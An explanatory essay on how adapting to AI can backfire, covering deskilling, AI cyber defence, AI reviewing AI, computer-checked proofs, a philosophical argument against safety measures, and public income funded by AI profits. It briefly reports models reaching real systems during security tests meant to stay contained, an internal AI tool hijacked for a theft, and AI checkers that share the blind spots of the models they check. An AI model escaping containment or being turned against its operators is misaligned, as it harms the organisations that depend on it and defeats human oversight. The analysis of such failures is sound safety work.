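Nobody has shown how many accidents this training has prevented. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that a few more or fewer could be luck, and aircraft have improved in the meantime. Practice improves performance in a simulator, so the training probably does some good.

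Unlike most workers, pilots can also practise emergencies in a simulator without hurting anyone, and they have to pass regular tests to keep flying. A radiologist or programmer who has stopped working without AI may not find out how much they have forgotten until they need the skill.

### How sensible choices can shrink the pool of skilled people

Airlines can afford to train pilots to fly manually partly because the FAA makes their competitors pay for the same training. Most employers that adopt AI face no such rule and may have good reasons not to train people to work without AI.

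Suppose a software firm loses $20,000 because a junior programmer works more slowly while learning without AI. Ten years later, the programmer's ability to catch faults that the AI misses is worth $60,000 to whoever employs them. If only one trainee in four stays that long, the firm can expect to get back $15,000, so it is better off skipping the training and hiring experienced programmers when it needs them. But if every firm does this, there will be few experienced programmers to hire.

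Wages could solve part of the problem. Juniors might accept lower pay in return for better training, as apprentices have long done, and firms would pay experts more as they became scarce. But juniors have to guess which skills will still be valuable in ten years, and once experts are scarce, higher pay cannot quickly produce more people with ten years' experience.

The decline is also easy to miss. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts and 40 retire each year. If only 20 newcomers a year reach full skill, 700 experts will be left after fifteen years. The profession may still get more done every year because AI does more of the work, so managers see no shortage. Similarly, few people noticed that the embanked islands of Bangladesh were sinking for lack of silt. Employers who expect AI to take over the whole job will have even less reason to train newcomers.

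Students face a similar choice on a smaller scale. A student with homework due tomorrow gains more from a chatbot that gives the answer than from one that gives hints, especially if classmates are getting full marks by using chatbots that give answers. The tutor in the Turkish experiment shows that a few instructions can prevent much of the harm, but someone has to insist that students use it.

AI developers may not study deskilling unprompted. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Only 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives, because companies earn little by encouraging people to use their products less. However, a keyword search misses papers that use other terms, and medical and education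 researchers publish elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin's trial shows that at least one developer has studied the problem.

The Veterans Health Administration decided to buy AI for all its facilities because of the trial, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. It was a good decision, since the facilities perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year and will find many more adenomas with AI. But once every facility has AI, the administration will lose a way of spotting problems, because it can no longer compare doctors who use AI with doctors who do not.

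Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. But if AI raises detection by 5 percentage points, doctors will miss adenomas in about five more of every 100 patients they examine without it. Practice on simulated cases, which pilots already use, would avoid these misses, provided that the cases resemble real ones closely enough.

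### When an old skill is not worth keeping

People have given up many skills without regret, and keeping a skill that nobody needs wastes time they could spend learning something else. Dominitz compares AI in colonoscopy to back-up cameras in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the cameras and have more accidents without them, "but what if the technology itself prevents accidents in the first place?"

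The argument holds if people can manage without the tool for a while or replace it quickly, and if they don't need the old skill to notice the tool's mistakes or to learn something else that matters. Finding ordinary adenomas nearly meets these conditions. If the AI fails one morning, the clinic can usually postpone that day's routine examinations, and doctors who are slightly out of practice will still find most growths.

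The same doctors also need to find growths that the AI tends to miss, such as sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and pale and can also turn into cancer. AI did not improve detection of these lesions at the veterans' hospitals. If doctors start looking for the AI's marks instead of searching the whole bowel, they may find fewer of them even while the AI is working normally. Neither an outage nor the adenoma detection rate, which usually excludes these lesions, would reveal the problem.

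For programmers, whether losing a skill matters depends on the skill. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI query. Remembering syntax is therefore reasonable to give up. The AI users did worse on the quiz, which tested reading code and finding errors in it, skills programmers need to check what an AI has written.

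School mathematics is worth learning for a different reason. Students need each year's material to understand the next year's, even though few adults will ever need to solve a textbook problem without a computer. A student who lets a chatbot do the early exercises may be unable to follow the later ones, including any that teach skills AI has not replaced. Unlike an expert who lets an old skill fade, a student has to make the choice before they can judge what the skill is worth.

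## Using AI to defend against AI and to check its work

A programmer who is out of practice at finding errors can ask another AI system to look for them. Companies and governments are doing something similar on a much larger scale, using AI to protect their networks from AI-assisted attacks and to review work produced by AI. Both uses are responses to a danger from AI, so they are maladaptation in the strict sense if they leave someone more vulnerable.

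Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive AI systems and give defenders access to them. The most capable AI systems are usually ahead of publicly available ones, so defenders who get them early could repair weaknesses before attackers find them. But they also warn against leaving high-stakes decisions to AI, because a system that decides better than people on average may sometimes decide much worse. To follow both recommendations, a defender has to use AI to find and fix flaws without letting it decide everything that happens on the network.

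### Why defenders delegate

Defenders turn to AI mainly because attacks are getting faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many best practices in cyber defence. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no planted weakness for the AI to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a similar attack could start after staff left for the day and finish before they returned.

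A real attack would be harder than this test. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test therefore does not show that an ordinary customer could break into a real company. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same network, so the models' abilities have grown quickly.

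Criminals also use AI, though mostly against familiar weaknesses. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but noted that none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI mainly let attackers exploit these weaknesses faster, more cheaply and in more places.

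The NCSC plans to respond with a national defence called Cyber Shield. Its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the agency fears attackers will "move at machine speed", leaving people little chance to react. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might defend a network without human intervention.

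Faster attacks can reduce a security team's fallback capacity even if nobody loses a skill. Suppose a team needs two days to investigate and stop an intrusion. That is fast enough against attackers who take a week, but not against attackers who take 15 hours, however much the team practises. The faster attackers have made the team dependent on AI, and refusing to use it would leave the network less safe. Dependence on a defensive AI is therefore maladaptive only if the AI also adds some danger of its own or weakens another defence.

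### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has helped defenders find many software flaws. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began a project in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. In the first month or so, they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older model.

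Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The company has an interest in advertising its models, but independent security firms did most of the checking. By 22 May the results were as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, reports that security researchers had checked | 1,752 |
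| Checked reports that described a real flaw | 1,587 |
| Checked reports confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some unchecked | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked reports described a real flaw, though the model often overrated how serious it was. That rate measures only false alarms, and nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. Missed flaws are less of a problem if attackers use similar models, which will probably miss many of the same ones, than if they have a better model or one that tends to find different flaws.

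People repaired the flaws much more slowly than the AI found them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches within its usual 90-day window. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down. Businesses that used another Anthropic tool on their own code did not have to wait for volunteers and did better, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

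The maintainers spend most of their time judging the reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, describes how this work has changed at the project, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Early AI-written reports described functions and crashes that did not exist, and in February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. Newer reports are usually right that a bug exists but often wrong about whether it is a security problem. Each takes hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

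Some large projects have kept up better. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in its core in October, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI can help fix flaws as well as find them. OpenAI says one of its models found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the same core, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

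Rushed software fixes can themselves cause damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that software makers and researchers had disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Within about a week that month, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages. Hendrix and Faler suggest that the rush to patch is breaking things. If they are right, a defence against attacks has caused some of the same disruption as an attack. Patching quickly may still be worthwhile, since a few hours offline usually does less harm than a serious break-in.

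Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* why defenders cannot delegate to AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it acts on the live systems it protects, where a bad patch can shut down a company just as a hacker can. Martin reports that Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. The agency also suggests judging which tasks to automate by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

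Requiring human approval gives up some of the speed that made defenders want AI. They can reduce this delay by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. A company might let an agent disconnect a suspicious laptop immediately, since someone can reconnect it the next morning, but require approval before the agent changes a power station's settings.

In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Chismon describes a more hopeful precedent. Tools that automated parts of hacking caused similar alarm in the 2000s, but defenders adopted them to test their own systems. The most disruptive period often comes before defenders adapt, and Chismon warns organisations not to spend it waiting for AI to protect them. Ordinary precautions, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login, keep working if a defensive AI fails, just as reflective roofs keep working in a blackout.

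### The theft from Binance

When a company gives an AI tool access to its systems, anyone who takes control of the tool gets that access too. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance found that the hackers had prepared for months, deceived staff with fake job interviews and used one of the exchange's internal AI tools as a stepping stone, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies the accusation.

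In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element of the hack was the company's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. AI may have played a minor part, since hackers who had spent months getting into the company might well have found another route without the tool. But the tool may also have been decisive. An AI assistant is most useful when it can reach many systems and act without asking for approval, and those same qualities make it just as useful to a thief.

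Which reading is right depends on what the hackers could have done without the tool. If it could reach systems that the deceived employees could not, it gave the hackers access they would otherwise have lacked. It probably just saved them time if it could only do what those employees could do.

The theft shows a weakness that has little to do with deskilling. It could happen without Binance's staff losing any skills or the tool breaking down. Tighter limits on what the tool could access might have helped, but more practice for the staff would not have.

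"Maladaptation" fits this case only loosely if the tool was an ordinary work aid and not a defence against AI. But many defensive systems need at least as much access as that tool had. An agent that repairs a power company's network has to be able to change that network, so a hijacker could use it to do a great deal of harm. The harm might also be harder to undo. By 31 October, 98 per cent of Binance's affected token assets had been replenished, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). A power company could not restore damaged equipment in a few days just by spending money.

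### Reviewing work that AI has produced

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so the outside check was useful. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

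People cannot read everything that AI produces at this pace. Suppose a team writes 2,000 lines of code a day and one engineer can review them all. If AI raises the output to 20,000 lines, the team can hire nine more reviewers, hold most of the code back, leave it unread or have an AI review it. AI review is fast, cheap and often sensible. Even curl's developers, who have had to deal with so many bad AI reports, now use AI to review code. But AI review also leads to the reliance on AI auditors that Bernardi and colleagues warned about.

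How much an AI reviewer helps depends on the errors it misses:

errors that get through = share of outputs that are wrong × share of those errors the checker misses

Suppose 10 per cent of an AI's outputs are wrong. If an independent checker misses 5 per cent of those errors, 0.5 per cent of all outputs are still wrong after checking. But if the checker is a copy of the AI that did the work, the misunderstanding that caused an error may also stop the checker from noticing it. If the checker misses half of the errors for this reason, 5 per cent of all outputs are still wrong, which is ten times as many.

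Adding checkers does little to solve this if they all miss the same kinds of error. The second column of figures below assumes that the AI cannot detect about 47 per cent of its own errors, however many times it checks, and that each checker misses 5 per cent of the rest.

| Number of checkers | Wrong outputs left, independent checkers | Wrong outputs left, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
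| One | 0.5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.025% | 4.75% |
| Three | 0.001% | 4.74% |

These figures are invented, and the real overlap between AI systems is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the errors that all of them missed. Stenberg says that people who run the same AI tools on curl send in duplicate reports, which is one sign of overlap. Tools that find the same bugs probably miss some of the same ones too, although the duplicated bugs could also just be easy to find.

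A laboratory could easily overestimate its checker. If engineers test the checker on errors they planted themselves, it may catch 95 per cent of them and still miss half of the errors the AI actually makes.

Such a mistake can leave the laboratory worse off than if it had never used the checker. Suppose 10 per cent of outputs were wrong before review, and human reviewers caught 60 per cent of those errors, leaving 4 per cent of outputs wrong. If the AI replaces the reviewers and misses half of the errors, 5 per cent will be wrong. If the reviewers stay and miss errors independently of the AI, only 2 per cent will be. But managers have little reason to keep paying human reviewers when the AI seems to catch almost everything.

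A better checker can also lead people to produce so much more that the total number of errors rises. If a team produces 1,000 outputs a week and 4 per cent are wrong after checking, 40 errors get through. If a better checker cuts that rate to 0.5 per cent but the team then produces 10,000 outputs a week, 50 get through.

People can find out how well an AI checker works by reading a random sample of the outputs it has approved. In a sample of 500, someone who recognised every error would find about 25 if the checker shared the blind spots of the AI it checks, and two or three if it were independent. But the laboratory would need people who can still recognise errors, and the programmers who learned with AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial did worse on a quiz that tested this skill.

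### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can often avoid trusting an AI reviewer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, but it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

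The core of Lean's checker is a fairly small program that applies fixed rules of logic. It rejects a proof if even one step does not follow from what came before, whoever wrote it. It did not learn mathematics from the same data as Claude, so it does not share Claude's blind spots. People still have to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem as stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. But the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof, and people can examine them closely.

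People can therefore know that an AI's work is right even when nobody could review it by hand. Programmers can also use the method to prove some things about software, such as that a program never writes outside its own area of memory. But someone first has to state exactly what the program should do. Nobody can write down in Lean everything that would make a patch safe for a busy hospital or make a research question worth asking. Chismon's complaint that defence often has no clear measure of success applies to much of the work that people now delegate to AI.

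Even in mathematics, people want more than correct answers. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

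The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed two months later illustrates their concern. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's certificate shows that the theorem is true, but it does not give mathematicians the ideas they need to prove the next theorem themselves. They can, however, study the proof for as long as they like. A 76,000-line version, less than half a per cent of the original length, appeared within five days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it.

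A theorem that people don't yet understand is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a similar lack of understanding would be more dangerous in AI research. If a laboratory confirmed that a new training method produces higher scores without knowing why, it would be less able to predict when the resulting system might fail.

### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Defences and checks might do harm even if they work well. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up might kill her, so a well-meaning onlooker should refuse to give it to her.

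They build an argument about AI with the same structure, from four premises:

1. AI is certain to have a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

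Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe, that people should not make AI safer. They exclude most ordinary precautions from the argument. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not let the instruments become more dangerous over time. AI is different because developers can keep building more powerful systems as long as nothing goes badly wrong, just as a town can keep growing behind a levee that has not yet failed.

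Some evidence supports the third premise. In May 2026, Anthropic was withholding models as capable as Mythos Preview from the public, and said it would release them once it had much stronger safeguards. Better safeguards therefore let more powerful models reach more people. They might also have prevented much misuse of those models, or of similar ones from less careful companies.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply to their own argument. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires great precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Even if AI improved safety as much as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and later lapses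 would be worse.

The slow repair of open-source software supports the point about fallible people, since human judgement delayed the fixes even after AI had found the flaws. Lean supports the optimists, because it checks work almost perfectly wherever people can state exactly what they want. But the optimists need a similar way to check how AI systems behave in the world, and nobody has one yet.

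Others reply that people can limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net under the climber would. The paper calls this "mitigation", though in climate policy it would count as adaptation. It answers that the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. But it concedes that handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab as she fell, so a fall from higher up might do less harm.

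One remaining reply is that people might learn from the first failure, but the paper answers that learning may be too slow. Another is that the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm, to which the paper answers that the benefits are very uncertain. The last is that even if a catastrophe is unavoidable, preventing smaller disasters before it would still save lives. The paper answers that safety measures might bring the catastrophe forward by attracting more money to AI.

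These answers don't address the fact that a climber who falls goes back to the ground, while AI is no less powerful after it fails. Suppose the harm a failure could do starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and the AI fails every three years without safeguards and every six with them. The first failure does 8 units of harm without safeguards and 64 with them. But without safeguards, the AI also fails in year six, bringing the total to 72. The safeguards therefore still reduce the harm slightly, unless the early failure persuades people to stop or to build more carefully.

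The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people hold back after a small failure, and recent experience suggests they may not. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems in the summer of 2026 during security tests that were meant to stay contained. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But those incidents were tiny compared with the failures in the paper, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might change far more minds.

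The paper says that its argument might also support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, which would correspond to mitigation in climate policy. If governments capped the power of AI systems, safety measures would no longer allow developers to build systems above the cap, and the third premise would be much weaker.

Without such a cap, the argument is strongest against measures that mainly make a stronger model acceptable to release. It is much weaker against limiting what an AI tool can access or fixing old flaws in a water company's network. These two steps reduce the damage from many kinds of failure and attack, and they give developers little extra reason to build more powerful models.

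## Public income paid from AI profits

AI systems that can write, attack and repair software may eventually take over much other paid work. Governments could respond by taxing the AI industry, or owning part of it, and paying everyone an income from the proceeds. This would be adaptation, since it takes the loss of jobs as given. The payments would probably help, because Reckien and colleagues rated social safety nets among the better climate adaptations. The danger is that people who can no longer earn a wage would depend on whoever controls the AI profits.

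### What politicians and companies have proposed

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced the most detailed plan in June 2026. His bill would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. The largest American AI companies would give the fund half of their stock in a one-time tax, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. At June's share prices the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and paying out 5 per cent of it would give everyone in the country slightly more than $1,000 a year. The plan would also fund housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

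A payment of $1,000 is about a week's wages for someone who earns $25 an hour, so it would add to a wage but not replace one. To pay each of roughly 340 million people $30,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $200 trillion, or 29 times its starting value. Sanders expects the payments to grow if the companies do.

Paying out even 5 per cent could be difficult. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, points to Anthropic's and OpenAI's struggle to make a profit, and companies without profits rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its half of the industry would shrink to about 30 per cent in ten years, and it would lose votes at the same rate. People would give up some of their control over the companies to receive an income from them.

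OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would include citizens who own no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the company also proposes raising capital gains taxes for top earners and taxing corporate earnings from AI, but does not say how a government would finance the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

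OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A month earlier, President Trump had spoken warmly of a public partnership with AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A government stake, however, does not by itself pay anyone an income. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of Americans would support making AI companies share stock with a public fund, but that the White House's $27 billion equity strategy has no rule on such sharing.

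Two other proposals differ in who would hold the assets. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) instead proposes giving American adults technology stocks in their own accounts, similar to the government's Trump Accounts for children.

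### Why a state might stop needing its people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers to fund it, workers to run the economy, and soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. It therefore has reasons to educate people and give them a say, even if its rulers care little about them. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in schools and the rule of law with helping turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

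If AI did most of the work, the state would collect most of its revenue from AI companies and would have less to gain from its people's skills. Suppose it spends $200,000 educating a child who later pays $500,000 in tax, for a gain of $300,000. If AI takes the jobs and the same person pays only $50,000, the state loses $150,000. Voters might still want good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to provide them.

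In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, and suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average developed country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a similar reliance on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

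Citizens can also resist a government that ignores them by striking, protesting or refusing to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these checks too. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a government with automated surveillance and police needs fewer officers who might refuse to act. Rulers could then take away political rights with fewer consequences for themselves.

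Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people live comfortably from investments, redistribution or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) but lose their influence over the economy. Drago and Laine think governments might never offer a basic income, because a state that taxed AI heavily to pay for one could fall behind its rivals.

Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. People living on AI income could also vote to protect it. But pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments still need those workers. Nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs almost no one's work.

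Most of this danger would come from AI replacing workers. If a government did not pay people an income, they would still lose their wages and bargaining power, and would also be poorer. Like air conditioning in Phoenix, the payments are therefore maladaptive only if they add danger of their own.

Public income paid from AI profits could deepen dependence by making people less willing to resist job losses while employers still need their labor. It could also make the government reluctant to restrain AI companies, because any rule that cut profits would cut everyone's income. This would be a form of lock-in, like a town's growth behind a levee.

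### What happened in countries that live on oil

Oil states provide the nearest evidence, because a small workforce can produce most of the government's revenue. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule. The link also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not.

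Ross tested several explanations. An oil-rich government can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It can spend more on its security forces. Oil can also make a country richer without the social changes, such as more education, that tend to lead to democracy. All three resemble parts of the worry about AI. But the evidence on taxes is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little sign that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountability.

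Comparing countries can mislead, because something else may cause both reliance on oil and authoritarian rule. For example, a ruler who seizes private businesses will scare off investors, and oil may end up as the only large industry left. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dealt with this by following each country over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geography, could not affect the result. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no evidence that countries became less democratic as their resource wealth grew.

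Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the effect of oil had changed. Most of the years in the data provide little evidence about oil's effect, since no country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918 and only four did by 1949. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states, the difference was fivefold.

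Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of international companies had kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. After nationalisation, governments could live on those profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil held back democracy only once governments controlled the money. Public ownership of AI would transfer profits from companies to governments in much the same way.

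That is a reason to be careful about who runs a public fund, but a weak reason to leave all the profits with the companies. American AI companies, unlike the foreign oil companies that took their profits abroad, can spend theirs on influencing their own government. The timing of the change also has other possible explanations. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and many of the countries that became democracies after 1980 were in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union's collapse mattered far more than a lack of oil. Andersen and Ross allowed for worldwide changes from year to year, but this would not fully remove the effect of regional events.

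The result also concerns the survival of existing dictatorships. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, likewise concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is weaker. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

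Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich dictatorships were more likely to become democracies than those without oil. Dunning's explanation is that a government with oil money can pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear democracy. Once established, an AI fund might reduce conflict over taxes in the same way, but Sanders's plan would begin by taking half the stock of some very rich companies.

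Norway is the usual example of success. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service before it found oil. It now saves its oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The fund invests abroad, so its returns, unlike those of Sanders's proposed fund, do not depend on one industry. Norwegians receive the money as public services and lower taxes, not as personal payments. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries with weaker institutions could easily copy Norway.

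In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 1999, more than 80 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the earnings on government. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

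Payments and public services can also improve lives under unelected rulers. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar natural resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the wealth, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog found that autocrats spend more on their people when revolt is a credible threat. If AI removed that threat, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, an autocrat would have less reason to spend as Oman's rulers did.

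Norway and Alaska show that voters can keep some control over a large public income that few of them work to produce. But both places still depend on their people's work, and most residents could live without the payments. Unlike someone who loses a $1,000 dividend, a person who loses a $30,000 AI income after the jobs have gone has no wage to fall back on.

### Giving people power as well as income

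Whether people could defend an AI income depends heavily on who holds the assets and who can change the rules. The table compares five ways to organise such an income.

| Design | Can the government stop the payments? | Who votes the shares? | Does the government gain from AI profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tax paid out through the budget | Yes, in any year | Existing shareholders | Yes |
| Government-owned stake | Yes, unless a law prevents it | The government | Yes, as owner and tax collector |
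| Shares in personal accounts | Only by taxing or seizing them | Each person separately | Only through taxes |
| Constitutional right to payment | Only by amending or defying the constitution | Depends on the source of the money | Yes, if taxes pay for it |
| Fund with trustees chosen by the public | Only by changing the fund's rules | The trustees | Only through taxes |

A government-owned stake gives officials the most direct influence over AI companies but also a conflict of interest, which Abdullahi raises about OpenAI's 5 per cent. Officials who regulate a company would lose public money if they forced it to delay a profitable product. Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.

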